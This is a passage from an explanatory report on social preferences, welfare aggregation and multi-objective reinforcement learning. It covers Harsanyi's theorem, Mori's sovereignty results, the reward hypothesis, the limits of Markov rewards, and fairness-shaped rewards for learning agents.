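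Suppose Ann thinks of the 1% as a "slight chance" and treats it as 2.5%, and rounds 89% to 90% and 11% to 10%. If $1 million is worth 1 to her, $5 million is worth 3 and nothing is worth −10, the first gamble is worth 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.95, less than the 1 she gets from the certain million. In the second choice, she treats both chances as 10%, so she chooses the larger prize. This explains both choices, but her probabilities for the first gamble add up to 102.5%, and the explanation depends on which chances she describes with the same word.

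Coarse languages can also leave a game without an equilibrium. The framework of Bjorndahl and colleagues can describe players who hate to live up to low expectations, and Capraro and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with such players. With the payoffs used earlier, Ann loses 6 if she defects when Ben was sure that she would. If Ben is sure that she will defect, she prefers to cooperate, so he is wrong. If he has any doubt, she is certain to defect, so his doubt is unjustified. Letting her randomise would justify his doubt, but she would then still prefer to defect.

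### Whether such a function can be wrong

In a language-based game, Ann can prefer one state of the world to another whenever she can describe the difference between them. If we can choose her language after seeing what she did, we can explain any choice she made. We describe each option together with the menu it appeared on, and give that description a utility of 1 if she picked the option and 0 if she didn't.

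Suppose Ann picks one option from every possible menu drawn from *n* options. In 2002, the mathematician Gil Kalai and the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proved that *n* − 1 orderings are always enough to explain her choices, meaning that each option she picks is the best on its menu according to at least one ordering.

This is because we can take an option *x* that Ann doesn't pick when all *n* are available and, for each of the other options, write an ordering that puts that option first and *x* second. Whenever she picks something other than *x*, the ordering that puts her pick first explains her choice. Whenever she picks *x*, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ordering that puts the missing option first explains her choice.

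Suppose someone gives when she can only give or keep, but keeps when she can also take. With three options, two orderings are enough to explain her choices. One ranks keeping first, which explains why she keeps when she could take. The other ranks taking first, giving second and keeping last. It explains why she gives when she can't take, but it implies that she would rather take.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also showed that as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full *n* − 1 orderings. So we learn something about a person if two or three orderings explain her choices among twenty options, because so few would almost never explain a random pattern.

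Philosophers have had a parallel debate about morality. Suppose Ann believes that she shouldn't break a promise even to stop five other people from breaking theirs. If she only wanted to minimize broken promises, she would break hers. But we can rank outcomes from her point of view, placing any outcome in which she breaks her promise below any in which only others break theirs. Keeping her promise then leads to the best available outcome on this ranking. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that any plausible moral view can be recast in this way, which philosophers call consequentializing. Like Broome's redescription of a treat won in a fair toss, the method works by letting outcomes include how they came about.

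Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that the method has limits. For example, some people believe in moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, and maximising counts that option as right, so the method can't reproduce that verdict. Even where the method works, it reproduces the verdicts but not the reasons behind them. Ann may keep her promise to Ben because she gave her word, without thinking about how the outcomes rank from her point of view.

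The reply to the charge of emptiness is to fix a utility function's inputs in advance, and some revised models do this better than others. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2000) let utility depend on a person's identity, which includes ideas about how someone like her should behave. Their model is consistent with every experimental pattern that Capraro and colleagues review, which they count as a strength. But it fits those patterns only because we can assume whatever identity each one requires, so none of the experiments could have counted against it.

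Krupka and Weber's model is less flexible because the ratings come from people other than those whose choices it has to explain. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) also used a task unrelated to sharing to measure how much each person cares about rules. Each subject steered a stick figure past five traffic lights. The lights turned green after five seconds, and waiting cost money. People who waited longer gave more in the dictator game and contributed more to a public good. They also tended to demand more as responders in the ultimatum game.

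In 2020 Kimbrough and Vostroknutov calculated the norm instead of asking people about it. They assumed that the most appropriate outcome is the one that leaves the players with the least total regret about what they could have had. It follows that one outcome is never more appropriate than another if it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. The theory therefore can't explain why people refuse to tell lies that would benefit both players, or why some people in the trade-off game choose an equal division that gives somebody less and nobody more. These failures do show that the theory isn't empty, because it rules out some choices. Models that predict choices from people's ratings of appropriateness avoid these failures, but they need new ratings for every new set of instructions because they can't predict the ratings themselves.

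### The same person in another game

A stricter test measures a person's parameters in one game and uses them to predict her choices in another. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) applied this test to Fehr and Schmidt's model. The same subjects played an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a public-good game. The ultimatum game gave each person's α. To find β, they looked for the equal division that a dictator finds as good as keeping £20 and leaving the other person nothing. If that division is £12 each, then 20 − 20β = 12, and β is 0.4.

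β also affects other choices. Suppose two people can pay into a common fund, and each of them gets back 70 pence for every pound paid in. Paying in a pound costs Ann 30 pence and reduces her lead by a pound, so with a β of 0.4 she should match what she expects the other person to pay. Someone with a β below 0.3 should pay nothing.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann found that the model predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well but that of individuals less well. This can happen if, say, 40% of people have a β high enough to contribute and 40% do contribute, but they are often not the same people. Most tests of social preferences compare different groups of subjects, so they can't detect this mismatch.

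Jonathan Chapman and colleagues (2018) gave a large sample eight standard measures of social preferences. The answers fell into three almost unrelated clusters, for altruism, punishment and inequality aversion. According to Capraro and colleagues, Chapman concluded that no outcome-based preferences are consistent with this result. That seems too strong, because a function of payoffs with three independent parameters could produce three unrelated clusters. The result counts against models in which one or two parameters determine all of a person's social behaviour. Capraro and colleagues think that moral preferences can explain it, since some people may consider it right to give, others to punish and others to equalise payoffs. They may be right, but nobody derived the three clusters from a theory of morality beforehand.

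Other studies have found more stability. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people and found that those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and to do so again about four months later. Willingness to punish was again unrelated to cooperation. Adrian Bruhin, Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) estimated how much people value others' payoffs and how strongly they reciprocate, and sorted them into three types: strong altruists, moderate altruists, and people who dislike being behind. People mostly stayed in the same type when they returned a few months later. A person's type also helped to predict her choices in further games, but her individual estimates added little or nothing. Individual predictions may therefore be difficult partly because estimates for one person are noisy.

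Predictions are worse outside the laboratory. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in several such games with their behavior in the field and their own reports of past behavior. Choices in the games explained little of either. A defender of norm-based explanations could answer that different norms apply when a stranger asks for help than when an experimenter hands out money. To test this, researchers would have to measure the norms in both settings before looking at what people do.

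## Whether concern for others should count in social welfare

Economists built the models described so far mostly to predict what people choose. Governments also want to know whether a tax or a new hospital makes people better off, and a utility function that predicts choices may not measure that.

Suppose Ann can take a holiday, which is worth 10 to her, or stay home and help her friend Ben through an illness. If she stays, the week is worth only 3 to her, but Ben is better off by 12. She puts a weight of 0.8 on his benefit, so staying has a utility of 3 + 9.6 = 12.6, and she cancels the holiday. This utility function predicts her choice correctly, but if we also use it to measure how well her week went, it implies that her week was 2.6 better than the holiday would have been, although she seems to have had a worse week for Ben's sake.

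Harsanyi's remedy for mistaken preferences is to ask what a person would want if she knew the facts, but that doesn't help here because Ann made no mistake. We could say that helping a friend is part of a good life. This is plausible for a close friend, but less so for the woman who gave up her savings to protect a forest she will never visit. If the forest survives, she gets what she wanted, but she may never hear about it. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, raises the same question about a wealthy person who prefers a tax system with higher taxes on the wealthy because he thinks them fair, even though he can afford less under it.

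### Harsanyi's weighted sum

How we answer matters because of a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, state it, the theorem has three assumptions. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, society does too, and society respects a version of the Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer an option if everybody does. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

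W = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ

Roughly, if two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. Society's ranking can therefore depend only on people's expected utilities. Since society also values a mixture of two lotteries at the average of their values, this dependence must be linear.

The formula limits how much society can care about equality. Suppose two people have equal weights and each person's utility is the square root of her income. Society then prefers giving each person 4, for a total utility of 4, to giving one person 8 and the other nothing, for a total of 2.83. If people were neutral toward risk, their utilities would be linear in income and society would be indifferent. So society's dislike of unequal incomes depends entirely on people's dislike of risk. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) report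 in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* that Harsanyi saw the theorem as a key argument for utilitarianism, but many commentators took it as bad news. Anyone who wants more equality than the formula allows has to override people's preferences or give up expected utility for society, as Diamond did with his coin toss.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. It also doesn't restrict what the individual utilities depend on, so if people care about each other, the sum includes that concern.

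### Counting one unit twice

Let a parent's utility be her own consumption *p* plus half her child's consumption *c*, and let the child care only about his own. With equal weights, the sum is

W = (p + c/2) + c = p + 1.5·c

Suppose social welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, and a parent's utility is her own consumption plus half of her child's. A unit of consumption then adds 1.5 to social welfare if it goes to the child and 1 if it goes to the parent. The child's unit counts for more because his parent cares about him, even if he needs it no more than she does. If two parents and four grandparents each put a weight of 0.5 on his consumption, a unit for him adds 4, while a unit for an orphan with no such relatives adds 1. Hatred has the opposite effect. If three neighbours each put a weight of −0.4 on a man's consumption, a unit for him lowers social welfare by 0.2, so destroying his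 property would raise social welfare by this measure.

According to Mori, Milgrom's *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) argued against including concern for others in welfare analysis because of this double counting. The chapter appeared in a book on contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay for something, such as a cleaner river. Suppose a safety project is worth 8 to a grown-up son and costs him 10 in tax. His mother puts half as much weight on his gains and losses as on her own, so she may tell an interviewer that his extra safety is worth 4 to her. Adding this to his 8 gives 12, so the project seems worth its cost of 10. But his tax bill is also as bad for her as losing 5 of her own, so the project makes both of them worse off.

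If the mother cares about her son's safety but not about his money, her 4 is a real benefit. If she paid 3 of his tax, each of them would be better off by 1. So adding her answer to his is a mistake if she wants for her son what he wants for himself, but not if her concern is paternalistic in the sense used earlier.

### Which preferences to leave out

In his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what others do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his argument that treating people with equal consideration and respect requires us to respect their personal preferences but ignore their external ones, partly to avoid double counting. Ignoring external preferences would mean that an orphan counts as much as a well-loved child.

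The line between personal and external preferences is hard to draw. A passenger who wants a bus without people of another race has a preference about her own journey, but it is based on what she thinks of them. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem when discussing what he calls "laundering preferences".

Harsanyi excluded fewer preferences, leaving out antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. In a 1977 essay reprinted in the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill toward others, which can't oblige anyone to help a sadist hurt somebody. Excluding antisocial preferences protects the man with hostile neighbours, but the well-loved child still counts four times as much as the orphan.

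Harsanyi's rule also requires us to know people's motives. Someone with a high α in Fehr and Schmidt's function may resent other people's good fortune, or she may think the division is unjust and object just as strongly on behalf of a stranger. The rule would exclude her preference if it came from resentment, but perhaps not if it came from a sense of injustice, and her choices between payoffs for herself and one other person may be the same either way.

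### The case for counting concern for others

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that economists should include people's concern for others in social welfare. Sen had objected that judging a society only by the welfare of its members is very restrictive. Manski replies that a person's utility can depend on anything she cares about, including justice. He quotes Fehr and Charness, who find it senseless to compute optimal policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. They point out that many people are altruistic or dislike inequality, and that economists claim to respect people's preferences.

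Manski also quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who wrote in 2021 that economists usually ignore such feelings to keep the allocation of resources from depending on the "contingent distribution of benevolent and malevolent feelings". Manski reads this as a way to simplify the analysis, but it is also a moral reason, which the orphan example supports.

One of Manski's own models shows how much can change when we count a dislike of inequality. Suppose a government can offer a new treatment to some share *s* of the population, chosen at random. Let *g* be the average benefit to a person who gets the offer, and let *b* be how much people on average dislike unequal opportunities. If we leave out any wish to see more people get the offer for its own sake, welfare changes by

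g·s − b·s·(1 − s)

The second term is zero when everybody or nobody gets the offer and largest when half do. With *g* = 1 and *b* = 4, offering the treatment to 80% raises welfare by 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, but offering it to 70% lowers welfare by 0.14. If there is only enough of the treatment for 70%, the best policy is to offer it to nobody.

Manski presents a ban on a treatment as the consequence of a strong enough preference for equality. The ban would withhold the treatment from people it would help because others dislike the inequality, which is a serious drawback of respecting preferences. One could accept the ban if people really would rather go without the treatment than see others go without it. But the example also gives some support to measuring welfare by what happens to each person.

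### Letting people decide what affects only them

Mori shows that a principle about personal freedom leads to that kind of measure. Each person has a set of possible individual outcomes, such as what she consumes or which treatment she receives. A social outcome specifies one individual outcome for each person, and at first Mori allows every combination. People and society both rank lotteries over social outcomes by expected utility.

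He then assumes mutual independence, meaning that nobody cares how her own outcome correlates with other people's. Ann must be indifferent between the earlier coin toss that gives her and Ben the same payoff and the one that gives them opposite payoffs. Her utility is then the sum of a part that depends only on her own outcome, which Mori calls self-regarding utility, and a part that depends only on everyone else's.

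He requires society to respect individual sovereignty. If two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. Suppose climbing a mountain is worth 1 to Ben, and each of five relatives has a utility 0.5 lower if he climbs. The sum of their utilities falls by 1.5 if he climbs, so a society that maximised it would stop him, while one that respected his sovereignty would let him climb. The condition also lets people take risks that society would prefer they avoided. For example, a law that makes a car passenger wear a seatbelt against his will violates the condition, even if both he and society want him to escape injury.

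Mori proves that under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. The proof starts with two lotteries that differ only in how Ben's outcome is correlated with everyone else's. Ben is indifferent between them, so society must be too. The same holds for each person, so society's utility splits into one part per person. Ben's part must rank every lottery over his own outcomes as he does, so it is a positive multiple of his self-regarding utility. His relatives' feelings can affect only the size of that multiple.

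The assumptions behind this result exclude much of the behaviour described in this report. Someone with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences violates mutual independence, because she cares whether she and Ben win together. Mori's agents can care about inequality among other people, but not between themselves and others.

Sovereignty also restricts society only when society can change one person's outcome without changing anyone else's. If three people must occupy three houses, nobody can move unless someone else does, so sovereignty imposes no restriction. With a fourth house, people can move one at a time, and Mori proves that the theorem holds again. The same is true of schools with spare places. The theorem is therefore more useful for seatbelts than for dividing a fixed number of school places.

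### Taking the weights from people's own concern

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and Mori proposes to derive them from how much people care about each other. He needs a stronger assumption to do this, namely that everyone cares at least a little about every other person and agrees with each person about what is good for that person.

If we fix the scale of each person's self-regarding utility, we can compare the weights that different people use. Suppose Ann weights her own utility and Ben's at 4 to 1, while Ben weights hers and his at 1 to 1. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(4 × 1), so society weights Ann and Ben at 2 to 1. The geometric mean gives this result whichever person we put first, but the ordinary average does not. With Ann first, the ratios 4 and 1 average 2.5, or 2.5 to 1 in Ann's favour. With Ben first, the ratios 1/4 and 1 average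 0.625, or 1.6 to 1 in Ann's favour.

Mori proves that with at least three people, only this rule meets three conditions:

- When a choice affects only some people, society considers only how everyone weighs the interests of those people.
- If everyone has the same preferences, society has them too.
- It doesn't matter who holds which preferences.

With three people, society's ratio of Ann to Ben times its ratio of Ben to Carol must equal its ratio of Ann to Carol. Much of the proof relies on this requirement.

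But the weights people put on each other bring back the problem of the orphan. Suppose nine out of ten people put a weight of 1 on everybody except Dan, who gets 0.1, while Dan weights all ten equally. Society's weight on Dan is then 0.1 to the power of 0.9, or about an eighth of anyone else's. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices and favour those with many friends or large families. He suggests reading the rule as a description of how politics works, in which case the danger is a reason to have courts and constitutions that don't simply follow people's preferences. That reading seems wise, because using the rule to determine what society ought to do would let a majority decide how much a minority's suffering matters.

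### The opposite result from unanimity

Mori's rule can also reject a change that everyone wants. In his example, which uses the weights below, a change would make Ann worse off by 1.1 and Ben and Carol better off by 1 each.

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carol | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | +0.025 |
| Carol | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | +0.025 |
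| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.1 |

All three favour the change, including Ann, who bears the cost, but society opposes it. This violates the Pareto principle, which Mori gives up.

Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone's. They show that if social welfare rises with each person's utility, people's ethical views determine it almost entirely. For example, how much people dislike income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much society may dislike inequality.

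In a weighted sum of utilities, the approval of onlookers can outweigh the effects on the people directly involved. Suppose a policy lowers Ann's utility by 1, raises Ben's by 0.9, and raises that of each of a million other people by 0.001 because they approve of it. With equal weights, their approval adds 1,000 to the total, while the effects on Ann and Ben together subtract only 0.1. Similarly, if Ben wants to climb a mountain, his own interest in doing so can be outweighed if enough people disapprove of climbing. Eden and Piacquadio conclude that if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, social welfare must be paternalistic too.

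The two theories differ on whether society must follow everyone's unanimous preference or let each person decide what affects only her. In the table, society could satisfy both principles by adding up the three people's full utilities, because they agree about what is good for each of them. The principles conflict when people disagree with Ben about his own life. Under Harsanyi's formula, a positive weight on his relatives' full utilities moves society's ranking of his options closer to theirs.

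Which principle to give up depends on what social welfare is for. If it measures how well people's lives go, it isn't strange that the total falls when Ann makes a sacrifice, even one she wants to make. If it is a rule for making collective decisions, it is hard to justify refusing a change that everybody wants. But as the example of Ben's mountain shows, such a rule gives him little protection if it counts everyone's opinion of how he should live.

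### What markets don't reveal

An economist who counts people's concern for each other still has to find out how strong it is, and market behaviour may not show this. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) worked out when people with social preferences buy and sell exactly as selfish people would.

The main condition is separability, which means that a person's ranking of the bundles of goods she could consume doesn't depend on what others consume or can afford. Someone who wants an expensive car only if her neighbours have one violates it. Fehr and Schmidt's player satisfies it if she compares how much each person enjoys their own goods, rather than how much money each has. Ann may hate that Ben is richer, but she can't change that by buying bread instead of rice, so she buys whatever she likes best. A person must also want more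 for herself whatever others consume, which in a two-person economy requires a β below 1. If everyone meets these conditions, takes prices as given and can't affect others' consumption, and firms maximise profits, the market equilibria are the same as in an economy of selfish people.

Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that even the assumption that firms maximise profits can fail, because many small shareholders who envy a large one might vote against it. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, found that social preferences affect demand when there are public goods, and that under uncertainty, people who have them typically don't behave as if they were selfish.

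Even where people who care how others fare reach the same equilibria as selfish people, they may judge them differently. A competitive equilibrium among selfish people is Pareto optimal under standard assumptions, but it need not be if people care how others fare. In an extreme example that Dufwenberg and colleagues call the "Hateful Society", each of two people subtracts twice the other's enjoyment from her own. If each gets 1 unit of enjoyment from her goods, each has a utility of −1, and both would be better off if they destroyed everything. Dufwenberg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that people could always share extra resources in a way that pleased everyone. The market can then reach any Pareto-optimal outcome after a suitable redistribution of wealth, but without that redistribution its outcome may still be inefficient.

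Suppose ten rich people each put a weight of 0.2 on a poor man's consumption. As in Arrow's example of voluntary giving, none of them would give anything alone. But if a tax took 1 from each of them and gave him 10, each would gain 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. All eleven people want the tax, though none would reveal this by what they buy. An economist who added up only each person's own consumption would count a loss of 10 and a gain of 10, and conclude that the tax made no difference.

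## Agents that act over time: one reward or several

A programmer who wants an artificial agent to serve several goals faces much the same question as a government that serves many people, namely whether to add them up. The agent also makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it can do later. The standard way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes a state (the situation it is in), takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A policy specifies what to do in each state, or with what probability to do it. By trial and error, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

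r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Computer scientists call the total the return.

The return serves as a utility function, since the agent ranks policies by their expected return. But the method assumes more than von Neumann and Morgenstern did. The utility of a whole course of events has to be a sum of separate rewards, and each reward is normally Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

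### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues, went further and argued that intelligence can be understood as a means of maximising reward.

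Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an intelligent agent needs several separate rewards, and that weights can't produce some compromises. Suppose a household robot can spend all its time helping Ann, who then benefits by 1 while Ben gets nothing, or all its time helping Ben, with the opposite result. If it splits its time, it wastes some going back and forth, so each benefits by only 0.4. With a weight of *w* on Ann and 1 − *w* on Ben, the three policies score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. One of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the split, although many people would choose it.

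They also noted that an agent that tracks several rewards separately can adapt almost at once when its priorities change, while one that has only seen a combined reward has to learn again. This is a good practical reason to keep rewards separate, regardless of what a single reward can express. Their argument from biology is weaker. They argue that one signal could not combine animals' separate drives, because animals must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. But a single reward can depend on both how hungry and how badly hurt the animal is, so different degrees of urgency don't by themselves require two rewards.

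### When one reward is enough

The dispute has since become more precise. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way, and we can ask which rankings rewards can express. They recount a 2021 proof by Abel and others that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some division of policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express.

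Taking turns is an example. Suppose the robot makes one visit in the morning and one in the afternoon, and we want it to visit Ann once and Ben once, in either order. Its state records only the time of day. Together, the two fair plans (Ann then Ben, Ben then Ann) contain the same four visits as the two unfair ones (Ann twice, Ben twice). Whatever reward we attach to each visit, the returns of the fair plans add up to the same total as those of the unfair plans, so the fair plans can't both have higher returns than both unfair ones.

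Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for one Markov reward to express it. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If *t* is a single step and *h* is what follows, the five axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function with

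u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

The discount factor may differ from step to step, which lets the theorem cover both tasks that end and tasks that continue forever. It also lies between 0 and 1, so a step can shrink or erase the difference between two possible futures but never reverse it. Taking turns requires a reversal, because after a visit to Ann the better future is a visit to Ben, and vice versa.

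The result replaces Sutton's hypothesis, a vague claim about all goals, with five conditions that we can check for a particular goal. It neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt three of the four older axioms: completeness, continuity and independence.

### Goals that are not weighted sums

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents with several rewards and a rule for combining them. They asked when a single Markov reward would rank all policies as the rule does, and proved that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. They note that this is Harsanyi's theorem applied to reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of people.

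The theorem excludes several natural rules, including maximin, which ranks each policy by the lowest of its expected total rewards. Suppose one policy scores (1, 0) and another scores (0, 1). Tossing a coin at the start to decide which to follow scores (0.5, 0.5). The maximin scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, so maximin ranks the toss strictly above both policies. No weighted sum can do this, because it gives the toss the average of the two policies' scores, just as expected utility did with the parent's coin toss.

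Skalse and Abate show that a single reward also cannot represent lexicographic rules, rules that count how many rewards reach a threshold, or rules that maximise one reward once another is high enough. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a maximin rule when the same reward is the lowest under every policy.

The single reward is required to reproduce the whole ranking of policies because learning seldom finds the best one, and the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. If we only wanted to make one particular policy the best, and that policy didn't randomise, some Markov reward would always do it. A single reward with a heavy penalty can also achieve lexicographic goals in an environment we know well. Suppose safety comes before earnings, and any two policies that don't randomise have either the same chance of an accident or chances that differ by at least 0.001. If their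 earnings differ by at most 100, a penalty of more than 100,000 per accident makes the agent choose as a lexicographic agent would. In a new environment where the chances differ by one in ten million, the same penalty may be far too small.

A Markov reward also can't express caution in general. Skalse and Abate consider someone who would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing. An ordinary utility function can represent this preference by taking the square root of the total, which makes the sure thing worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable courses of events the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit, so one return can't be the square root of the other. This is because a reward of 9 raises the square root by 3 if the agent has nothing so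 far, but only by 1 if it already has 16, and a Markov reward doesn't depend on what the agent already has.

Some goals concern what an agent could do, as well as what it does. One example is "You should always be able to return to the start." Players in dictator games who gave less when they could also have taken money were, in a way, also responding to what they could do. In any one environment, some ordinary reward can replace such a goal, but no single reward works in all environments. For the first example, a programmer would have to list by hand, for each environment, every state from which the agent can return to the start.

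### What memory can restore

The obvious remedy is to include more of the history in the state. If the robot's state in the afternoon records whom it visited in the morning, a reward for visiting the other person makes it take turns. If the state records the running total, the reward at each step can be the increase in the total's square root. Bowling and colleagues show that this works generally, given only the first four axioms. We can define the reward for each step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The agent, or whoever rewards it, may have to remember everything, although a few facts are often enough. Abel and Ho mention recent work that adds a running total to the state so that an agent can aim to keep its return within a certain range.

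Memory doesn't help when a preference violates the first four axioms. Here it matters whether we apply a rule to the expected totals or to what actually happens in each run, a distinction that Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) draw in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*. In their example, a power plant that must keep its emissions below a yearly limit can let them vary from day to day, but one that pays a fine for every bad day can't. For the household robot, the two readings of maximin give different answers:

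| Policy | Expected benefit to Ann | Expected benefit to Ben | Lower of the two expected benefits | Expected value of the lower benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Split its time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column is an expected utility over histories, so a robot that tracks both totals can learn from a single reward to split its time. The column before it expresses a concern for equal chances, which violates independence, so no single reward can represent it, even if the robot has unlimited memory.

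Constraints on averages have the same problem, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its average delay at or below 10 minutes. A plan that earns 2 with a 10-minute delay is better than one that earns 6 with a 20-minute delay, because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose each plan is mixed equally with a third that earns nothing and is never late. The first mixture earns 1 on average with an average delay of 5 minutes, and the second earns 3 with an average delay of 10 minutes. Both mixtures are allowed and the second earns more, so the ranking reverses.

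Bowling and colleagues are more hopeful about risk. In their example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1, and its designer dislikes variance. Suppose he scores the total by its average minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 then scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first number makes the total 1 every time, which scores 1. The agent can only do this if it remembers the first number, and Bowling and colleagues conclude that a fuller state overcomes the difficulty. With that state, we could produce the behaviour by rewarding the agent for ending with exactly 1, but the reward wouldn't represent the designer's preference. He ranks a certain 1 above a certain 0, but a certain 0 above an even chance of either, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. These rankings violate independence, so a reward that produces the right behaviour in this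 task may fail in another.

### Rewards in strict order

Lexicographic goals violate only continuity, and a list of rewards can represent them in place of a single reward. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose extension of Hausner's theorem came up earlier, add an axiom called memorylessness to the three remaining axioms. It requires that an event either leave the ranking of possible futures unchanged or make all of them equally good, as when the task is over. Utility then has the same form as in the theorem for single rewards, except that r(t) is a list and a table of numbers replaces the discount factor. With this table, a lower-ranked value never affects a higher-ranked one.

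Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The agent first compares lotteries by their probability of avoiding that outcome, and considers everything else only if those probabilities are equal. Rewards add to the second number in proportion to the chance that the run ends safely, so a reward of 10 today adds 8 if there is a 20% risk of disaster later.

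Agents with lexicographic goals are in some ways easier to handle than agents with constraints. If they discount future rewards, they always have a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomising. With a constraint on averages, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic goals satisfy but constraints violate.

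They suggest using lexicographic goals to keep an AI system inside a closed test environment, but concede that goals which permit no trade-offs may be uncommon. The problem of tiny risks, raised earlier, is also worse for an agent that acts over time, because it faces such risks at every step and can usually only estimate them. Errors in its estimates may then determine almost everything it does.

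### Agents that compare their rewards

Researchers have also put social preferences into the rewards of learning agents. A common test is a video game called Clean Up, in which agents eat apples that grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning gives no reward. Agents that each learn from their own reward fail to cooperate.

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave such agents Fehr and Schmidt's function. Agents may eat apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single moment would reveal little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. An agent with a high β, which dislikes being ahead, has a reason to do its share of the cleaning. One with a high α, which dislikes being behind, has a reason to punish agents that take too much, for example by firing a beam at them.

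In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents a target for social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the ratio of others' rewards to one's own as an angle. A target of 45 degrees corresponds to equal rewards. If an agent with this target has a total reward of 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18 degrees, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the 27-degree difference.

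Both methods assume that the agents are in similar positions. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show what can go wrong with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers (the first player's come first):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
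|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First player defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

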